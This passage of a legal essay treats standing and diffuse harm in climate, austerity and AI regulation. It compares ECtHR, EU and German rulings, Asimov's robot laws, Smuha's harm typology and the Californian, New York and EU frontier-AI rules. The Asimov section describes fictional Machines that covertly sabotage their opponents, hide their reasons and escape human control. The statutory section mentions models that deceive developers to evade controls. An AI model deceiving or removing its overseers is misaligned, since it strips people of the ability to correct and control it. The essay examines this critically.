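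Kınık objects in *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases* that applicants from a vulnerable group have to show that they are more vulnerable than the rest of the group. Scientists can rarely supply this evidence, because they usually measure the effects of climate change on populations. Suppose an association has 2,000 members, all women, and heatwaves add 1 in 1,000 to each member's yearly risk of death. On average, the heat would kill two members a year, and the chance of at least one such death in a year is 86%. But no member could show beforehand that the heat was likely to kill her, and if she died, her doctor might be unable to say whether the heat was the cause. Only someone who can act for all 2,000 members can bring those deaths before a court.

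Kınık also finds it inconsistent that an association, which can't suffer from heat, may sue when the women who do suffer may not. The British judge Tim Eicke, who cast the only vote against the finding on Article 8, instead found the ruling too permissive. He thought that by admitting the association the majority had created the *actio popularis* it claimed to be avoiding. A defender of the ruling can reply that the association acts for particular people, much as a lawyer does. The comparison only partly holds, because a lawyer can't normally bring a case that none of her clients would be allowed to bring.

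### Oil licences and petrol sales

The next major ruling, *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, was announced on 28 October 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Norway*, 2025). Two environmental organisations and six individuals had challenged ten licences that Norway granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The six were young campaigners, three of them Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe. According to Kınık, they submitted reports that warming threatens reindeer herding and fishing. The court accepted that climate change endangers the Sámi way of life, but not that the three applicants' own hardships were of "high intensity". It also found no medical evidence for what the six said about their mental health.

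The organisations had standing, even though Greenpeace Nordic isn't a membership association. In their case, the court recognised a new duty for states to assess the effects of an activity that could seriously harm the climate before allowing it. They must do so in good time, in good faith and with the best available science. For oil and gas, the assessment must include the emissions from burning the fuel abroad, and the public must have a say while all the options are still open.

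Norway granted the licences without first assessing the emissions from exported fuel. The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation, because the authorities could assess those emissions later, before approving production. The applicants had argued that this would be too late and would hide the total, since each later assessment would cover only one field. They said exported fuel accounted for 95% of the emissions from Norway's oil and gas. Their objection resembles the one about risky bank deals, each of which adds almost nothing to the danger of a crash. Norway answered that the companies had given up all ten licences, so nobody would ever burn any oil because of them. That is a good reply about those licences, but the same problem could arise the next time Norway opens an area for exploration.

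In December 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), rejected a case brought by three Austrians and the environmental group Global 2000. They had asked the economy minister to use a law regulating trade to ban the sale of fossil fuels in stages. One applicant, an 85-year-old man, said he had had a heart attack but sent the judges no evidence of it. A 28-year-old woman cited the number of years she would have to live with a warmer climate, and a farmer cited the effects of drought. The court found that none of the three had victim status. It also doubted Global 2000's standing but left the question open. It held that Article 8 doesn't entitle applicants to a particular measure from a particular minister under a law of their choice.

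None of the 13 individuals in the Swiss, Norwegian and Austrian cases passed the test. Peters (2026, *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*) lists further cases against Italy and Germany that the court has declared inadmissible, and mainly blames the strict rules on victim status. Strasbourg Observers (2025) calls the threshold "prohibitively high". The Austrian case is weak evidence for this, since applicants who send no medical records would probably fail a much easier test. The Norwegian case is more troubling, because the Sámi applicants had detailed evidence about their people and still could not get a hearing as individuals.

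### A clementine importer and the climate

The European Union's own court, in Luxembourg, is stricter still. Its rule goes back to 1963, when Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines, challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany charge a lower customs duty on them. Under the treaty, a private party can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to that party. According to *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, the court held that a decision concerns people individually only if it affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Anyone could start importing clementines, so Plaumann had no standing.

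In the Carvalho case, more than 30 people from Europe, Kenya and Fiji, together with an association of young Sámi in Sweden, challenged the EU's climate laws of 2018. The laws' target was a 40% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2030, and the applicants wanted at least 50%. They argued that climate change affects each person differently. A drought on a Portuguese farm, for example, isn't the same harm as the loss of reindeer pasture in Sweden. In March 2021 the Luxembourg court held that such differences did not single the applicants out in the way the Plaumann test requires. The Sámi association also failed, because under EU law an association that defends its members' interests generally needs members who could have sued on their own. The Strasbourg court later dropped this requirement for climate cases.

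Critics call this the Plaumann paradox, because the more people a measure harms, the less protection the court gives them. In 2002 Francis Jacobs, one of the court's legal advisers, proposed that a measure should be of individual concern to anyone whose interests it harms substantially. The court rejected his proposal. More recently, in a case about flavoured tobacco, it declined another adviser's invitation to soften the rule. The court has defended its test by saying that any looser reading would make the treaty's condition meaningless, but that seems wrong, because many people would still fail the test Jacobs proposed.

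The court's better argument is that people can sue in their national courts, which can then ask it whether the EU law is valid. That works well for an importer who refuses to pay a duty, but it is harder to use against a climate target that is too weak, because there may be no national decision to challenge.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the opposite view of standing in an order dated 24 March 2021, one day before the Carvalho judgment. Most of the complainants were young people. The court held that a law can affect someone's own rights even if it also affects a very large number of other people, and that complainants don't have to show that it affects them in a special way.

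The German judges also explained how a weak target harms a particular person. Germany's climate law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but set no adequate path after that. The government's expert advisers estimated that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. By 2030, less than 1 billion tonnes would be left. The state might then have to impose drastic limits on travel, heating and work, since nearly everything people do causes some emissions. A teenager in 2021 would spend most of her adult life under those limits, so the law already endangered her freedom. The court did not find that Germany had failed in its separate duty to protect people's lives and health.

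Parliament responded within months. It raised the target for 2030 to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

| Court | When an individual can sue over climate policy | When an association can |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | If she is highly exposed and has a pressing need for protection | If it represents people at risk, even if none of them could sue |
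| EU Court of Justice | If the measure singles her out | Usually only if some of its members could sue |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | If the law affects her own rights, however many others it affects | Not on behalf of nature or the public |

I think the German court was right about individuals. A claim-right belongs to one person, and she doesn't lose it because her neighbours have it too. The court's approach also didn't let judges take over climate policy. In January 2022 it rejected a series of complaints against the climate policies of German states, because the national carbon budget didn't bind each state separately. A court can admit a complaint and then find that the government has done nothing wrong.

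### Two rulings on Greek austerity

Even when a person has standing and a court agrees that a policy has harmed them, the court can miss much of what the policy does.

From 2010 Greece cut public wages and pensions in return for emergency loans from other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund. Ioanna Koufaki, a lawyer who worked for the Greek ombudsman, and ADEDY, a confederation of public sector unions, complained to the Strasbourg court that the cuts violated the right to property. In May 2013 the court declared *Koufaki and ADEDY v. Greece* inadmissible. Koufaki's monthly pay had fallen by about 23%, from €2,435.83 to €1,885.79. The judges decided that the cut would not leave her struggling to get by. They noted that pensioners had received a bonus to offset the loss of their holiday payments. They also thought it was not for them to say, in such a severe crisis, whether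 parliament had chosen the best solution.

Five pensioners' organisations instead used the collective complaints procedure of the European Committee of Social Rights, a body of independent experts that monitors a treaty called the European Social Charter. Only organisations can use this procedure, and they don't have to name a victim or go through the national courts first.

In the European Committee of Social Rights' *Federation of employed pensioners of Greece (IKA-ETAM) v. Greece* (2012), the federation complained about cuts to pensions and holiday bonuses. The Christmas bonus fell from about a month's pension to €400, and the Easter and summer bonuses fell from half a month's pension each to €200 each. For most people aged 55 or over, the government took 20% of any main pension above €1,200 a month. It also cut many supplementary pensions by about 30% and charged a levy of 3 to 14% on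 pensions of €1,400 or more.

Suppose a 65-year-old woman had a main pension of €1,300 a month and a supplementary one of €300, with bonuses on the main pension only:

| Cut | Loss per year | Share of her old income |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of her main pension above €1,200 | €240 | 1.1% |
| Smaller bonuses | €1,800 | 8.3% |
| 30% of her supplementary pension | €1,080 | 5.0% |
| Total | €3,120 | 14.3% |

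The government could defend each cut, taken alone, as modest. The federation claimed that the cuts together had pushed most pensioners below the poverty line.

In December 2012 the committee found in favour of all five organisations. It accepted that some of the cuts, such as the smaller bonuses and the reductions in high pensions, would have been lawful on their own. But together the cuts were bound to make life significantly worse for many pensioners, and the government had not properly studied that effect or discussed alternatives with the people concerned. The committee therefore held that Greece had broken its promise under the charter to improve social security progressively.

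The two bodies were applying different treaties, and Koufaki still earned much more than many pensioners received, so the outcomes don't show that an individual test failed and a collective one worked. Much of what the committee added up also consisted of successive losses to the same people. Contractualism allows adding up one person's losses, so a court that hears individuals could do it too. Procedure mattered more in the rest of the case. The organisations could ask what the cuts had done to pensioners in general and whether anyone in government had checked, while the judges in Koufaki's case mainly asked whether she could still manage.

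But the pensioners' victory had little direct effect. The committee can't order a state to do anything, and it later found that Greece still hadn't corrected the problem. In June 2015 Greece's highest administrative court held that further pension cuts made in 2012 were unconstitutional, partly because the government had not studied their combined effect. That ruling didn't entitle most pensioners to repayment for earlier years. After another ruling in 2020, the government repaid about €1.4 billion for eleven months of cuts.

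### What an association can and can't do

Associations make such cases affordable. If it costs €20,000 to challenge the pension cuts, the woman who lost €3,120 a year may sensibly decide not to. If 10,000 pensioners in her position share the bill, each pays €2, and together they have €31.2 million a year at stake. An association can also outlast its members. More than seven years passed between the Swiss women's first request and the judgment, and one of the four died in that time.

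It is less clear whom an association speaks for. The Swiss association's members chose to join it, but the court also lets an association represent other people at risk, who may never have heard of the association. Some older Swiss women presumably voted against the stronger climate law in 2021. They may care about the heat and still prefer cheaper petrol. An association can represent them without asking, and if it argues badly, the precedent may count against them later.

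The people in greatest danger may have no association at all. Lumerding and Maurer warn that governments can restrict or dissolve the groups that sue them, leaving people without victim status no way to enforce their rights. The problem is worse in a famine, because residents of a besieged town can hardly set up an association with the proper statutes and transparent governance that the Strasbourg court expects. They would need an organisation outside the siege to act for them, or a court that would hear a complaint from any one of them.

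Winning can also change less than people hope. The Strasbourg court set no target for Switzerland and left it to decide on measures under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. The Swiss parliament had already adopted a target for 2030 in March 2024, too late for the judges to include it in their assessment of the law. That June, parliament declared that Switzerland had done enough and accused the court of going too far. But the Committee of Ministers kept the case open in March 2025.

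Judges can limit their role by checking how a government reached its decision. The Strasbourg court did this with Norway's oil licences, and the Greek court did it with pensions. Both courts required officials to study the total effect before acting, which is useful when each cut or oil field looks harmless on its own. This leaves the choice of policy to elected politicians, but a government can still adopt a policy after a careful study shows that it will impoverish half a million people.

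## Safety rules that protect a person, humanity or society

Whoever drafts a safety rule must decide which harms it forbids. The rule can protect each person, humanity or society, and can require a minimum number of victims. Rules for intelligent machines are useful for comparing these choices because novelists and legislators have tried all of them.

### Asimov's First Law

The best-known rules of this kind are fictional. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, the writer Isaac Asimov introduced the First Law in a 1941 story and all three laws in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot from injuring "a human being" or letting one come to harm by doing nothing. The other two require robots to obey people and to protect themselves, unless doing so conflicts with an earlier law.

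Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as thought experiments for engineers. He points out that the First Law doesn't provide for a terrorist who threatens many lives. If a robot can save the hostages only by injuring the terrorist, it breaks the law whatever it does. Asimov's later robots decide such cases by counting people. In one story, a character explains that "we go by numbers" because judging people's talents or usefulness would take a robot too long.

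The duty to prevent harm also causes trouble. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people must work briefly in fairly harmless radiation, and robots keep "rescuing" them, so officials obtain robots that may not injure anyone but need not prevent harm. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. The officials face a version of the paralysis problem, since protecting people from every small risk stops the work, but removing the duty leaves them in serious danger.

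The First Law can fail to prevent a harm that several robots cause together. In another story, somebody orders one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it. The drinker dies, but neither robot knew that the milk was poisoned. One of Asimov's characters complains that the law really forbids only the harm a robot knows about. Diffuse harm usually happens the same way, with thousands of contributors instead of two.

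### From a human being to humanity

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant Machines run the world's economy. They shouldn't make mistakes, but a steel company produces too much, a canal falls behind schedule and a mercury mine's output drops. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these problems on purpose. People who want to get rid of the Machines hold important posts in the firms concerned, and the small failures make them lose their influence. Calvin concludes that the Machines now interpret the First Law as protecting humanity, which they think would suffer without them. They harm each opponent as little as possible and keep their reasons secret, because the truth would hurt people's pride.

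Asimov made this interpretation explicit in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where a robot formulates the Zeroth Law, which forbids robots to injure humanity or allow it to come to harm through inaction. This law overrides the First Law when they conflict. Asimov's reason was that a robot following only the First Law would have to protect one person even if this put humanity's survival at risk. For example, it could not kill a man to stop him releasing a deadly virus.

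Clarke finds several difficulties with the Zeroth Law. A roboticist in the novel asks whether anyone can point to humanity, as one can point to an injured person. Clarke notes that the word may mean all individual people or something distinct from them, like the state. People disagree about whether anyone can wrong humanity in the second sense. Even with the first meaning, a robot must estimate how its act will affect billions of people, which is far harder than seeing that it is about to hit someone. At the end of the novel, a robot called Giskard lets Earth slowly become radioactive because he thinks this will drive people to settle the galaxy. His uncertainty about whether he is right destroys his brain.

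The Zeroth Law also makes it easy to sacrifice individuals. In the novel, a dying detective compares a life to a single thread in a tapestry and tells a robot to think of the whole. Threshold deontologists allow rights to be violated only to prevent a catastrophe, but the Zeroth Law has no threshold, so any harm to humanity outranks any harm to a person. Suppose a robot predicts that a journalist's article will lower the world's output by a thousandth of 1%. If that counts as harming humanity, the robot must silence her. Asimov could have let robots break the First Law only to prevent a million deaths, but the robots would still have decided whether a million people were about to die.

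Clarke thinks people could lose control under the Zeroth Law without any robot rebelling. A mind-reading robot may make people forget its powers if knowing about them would do harm. Robots can also decide what "human" means, and may come to include themselves. People have similar reasons to distrust a government that decides for itself when there is an emergency. They can sometimes vote a government out, but in "The Evitable Conflict" the Machines remove the people who might have voted against them.

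Clarke thought designers could use the laws as guidelines, but he didn't recommend building either version into real machines. He expected that governments might delay large computer systems until the public had discussed independent studies of the systems' effects on society.

### Smuha's three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha bases a similar proposal on a distinction between individual, collective and societal harm. She illustrates all three with facial recognition. Suppose a city's police scan people's faces with software that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 Black people to a suspect, but only 1 in 10,000 white people. A Black man arrested because of a false match suffers individual harm. If the police scan 200,000 Black people, about 200 get false matches, and Smuha calls the sum of what they suffer collective harm. (Supporters of collective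 rights use "collective" differently, for what a group holds or loses jointly.) The societal harm is that everyone, including people the cameras never scanned, now lives in a city where the police treat people unequally because of their skin colour.

Smuha says that this societal interest goes beyond the sum of individual interests. But she also describes it as an interest people share in living in an equal society, which fits Raz's account of collective rights. Her argument therefore seems to work without counting society as an additional victim, as long as millions of people can have a strong interest together even if none of them has a strong enough complaint alone.

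She gives three reasons why lawsuits by individuals leave much of this harm unaddressed. Victims often don't know that an algorithm affected them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. In the threshold problem, the victim knows but has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. In the egocentrism problem, people agree to something that benefits them but harms others.

A case from Detroit shows that one person's claim can protect others if that person finds out how they were harmed. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a security video. His claim depended on a careless remark by officers during his questioning, which revealed the match to him. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

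The Cambridge Analytica scandal illustrates the egocentrism problem. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and through them the app collected data on up to 87 million users, or about 320 for each person who had agreed. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, then used the data to target voters. The case shows that one person's consent can expose others, though there is little evidence that the targeting changed many votes.

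### Remedies from environmental law

A factory's smoke also harms people who don't know about it, or who each lose too little to sue. Smuha therefore borrows three remedies from European environmental law:

- **Public oversight.** Officials must study the likely effects of a major project, and let the public comment, before they approve it. A government that wanted to use AI in its courts could similarly have to publish a study of the effects on democracy and the rule of law.
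- **Independent monitoring.** The European Environment Agency publishes information on the state of the environment, and a similar body could track what AI does to society.
- **Rights to take part.** Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, people can request environmental information without giving a reason, comment on plans and challenge unlawful decisions in court. Smuha would give people the same rights over public uses of AI, without making them prove that they had suffered harm.

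The right to go to court is narrower in practice than Smuha suggests. The convention lets countries require people to show a "sufficient interest", and the Plaumann test has stopped most people from bringing cases in the EU's own court. In October 2021 the EU relaxed its rules a little by letting 4,000 people from at least five member states jointly ask an institution to review a decision that may break environmental law.

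Smuha accepts that monitoring is harder when the harm is less tangible than an oil spill. She suggests dividing an idea like the rule of law into parts that researchers can measure, as the World Justice Project does in its yearly index. That would help, though a single score could stay the same if a country's courts became faster but less independent.

### The case for existing human rights

Other lawyers think governments should enforce the rights people already have. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that human rights law offers the most widely accepted and comprehensive tools for dealing with AI. On this view, new rights aren't necessarily needed when a system does a familiar harm faster and to more people. The article recommends human rights impact assessments, mandatory transparency, oversight bodies, and a say for the communities most at risk.

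In practice this is close to what Smuha wants, and she agrees that human rights remain essential. The disagreement is over how much of the harm rights describe, and they describe more than she allows. The covenant on civil and political rights entitles every citizen to vote in genuine elections, so someone who rigs an election violates millions of individual rights. In 2020 campaign groups persuaded a Dutch court that SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The gap therefore seems to lie more in who can find out about a breach and take it to court than in the list of rights.

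Slow economic harm is harder to fit into this approach. The covenant on economic and social rights recognises a right to "the continuous improvement of living conditions", but states need only work towards it as their resources allow. The United States has never ratified the covenant.

Just Security's article also objects that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does to marginalised groups. American states have nevertheless written laws about AI catastrophes.

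### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and meets all of these conditions:

1. The model would materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
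2. The harm would arise "from a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as lost property.

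New York will use the same definition from 1 January 2027. Its governor signed the final text in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) states that the law gives nobody a private right to sue over a breach, so victims would have to rely on other laws. In both states the attorney general brings cases for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

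The threshold of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the Californian bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, required more than 100 victims, so an incident that killed 60 people would not have counted. Critics see the same arbitrariness in threshold deontology, but it matters less here because the number mainly determines what companies must plan for, and a company that has taken precautions against an incident with 51 deaths is probably also prepared for one with 49.

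Some reporting duties don't depend on how many people are harmed. A developer must report losing control of a model if this injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Systemic risk in Europe

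The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for a "systemic risk". It defines the term as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". One widely used model could be enough to create such a risk, whereas systemic risk in banking comes from links between institutions.

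The Act's threshold is based on computing power instead of casualties. Systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*).

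Some organisations have a separate duty to assess the effect on individuals' fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to list the "categories of natural persons and groups" likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the EU's fundamental rights agency warns that the Act's broad definitions could also create loopholes.

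Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for giving the public no way to complain and for judging each system separately, without considering the combined effects of many systems. The final Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, without having to show personal harm. But the fundamental rights assessment still covers one organisation's use of one system.

### Sixty deaths and a slow decline

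Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model's expert advice to make nerve gas and kills 60 people in a railway station. The American laws describe this kind of incident. It would probably also count as a systemic risk in Europe, because anyone with access to the model could ask for the same advice.

Now suppose a frontier model that dispatches a city's ambulances fails and sends crews to the wrong addresses, and 60 people die as a result. The death toll is the same, but the error isn't murder or assault and the model hasn't escaped anyone's control, so the American definition probably doesn't cover it. Europe's fundamental rights assessment would require a public ambulance service to consider the danger to patients before using the system.

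For the slow decline, suppose a region has ten million workers who each earn $50,000 a year. As thousands of firms adopt AI, wages fall by 1% a year for twenty years. The workers lose $5 billion in the first year, five times California's threshold. By the twentieth year they earn about 18% less than at the start, a loss of about $91 billion a year. The American laws still don't apply, because there is no single incident and no firm has used a model for anything on the list.

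| Rule | Nerve gas kills 60 | Dispatch failure kills 60 | Wages fall for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's First Law | Covered if the machine knows what its advice is for | Covered only if the machine knows it is failing | Covered only if a machine knows it is harming someone |
| Zeroth Law | Covered if machines judge that it harms humanity | Covered if machines judge that it harms humanity | Covered if machines judge that it harms humanity |
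| California and New York | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| EU systemic risk | Probably covered | Covered if the fault comes from advanced capabilities and can spread | Possibly covered |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Not covered | Covered for a public service, once the duty applies | Mostly not covered |

The European definition comes closest to covering the decline, since falling wages could harm "society as a whole". But the risk must be specific to the most capable models, so if firms replaced most of their workers with smaller, cheaper models, the resulting losses wouldn't count. Each developer could also argue that wages would have fallen without its model. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;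 and harmful manipulation. Economic decline isn't on the list, though developers must also look for other risks.

### What a threshold can count

The wage losses easily exceed California's billion-dollar threshold, but they don't qualify because they don't result from a single incident, as the law requires. This requirement also excludes many smaller accidents, since thirty separate failures that each kill 40 people would cause 1,200 deaths without any of them reaching the threshold.

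A threshold can cover diffuse harm if it is based on a rate across a population. The famine test applies such a threshold to deaths, regardless of who caused them. American law does something similar for unemployment, without requiring anyone to find out which employer or policy caused the job losses. Under the main test for extended benefits, a state pays them when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming unemployment benefits over a 13-week period and that percentage is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

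Even this kind of test can miss a slow decline. If the share of workers claiming benefits rises from 6% to 6.2% and then 6.4% over three years, the latest figure is only about 105% of the average for the previous two, so the extra payments never start. Prolonged unemployment after the crash of 2008 caused a similar problem, and in 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two.

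Comparing wages with those in a fixed year would work better. If legislators set the limit at 5% below the starting level, the region's wages would fall below it in the sixth year. Legislators could then begin payments to workers without blaming anyone, but they would need another rule to decide which of the thousands of firms had to change their practices.
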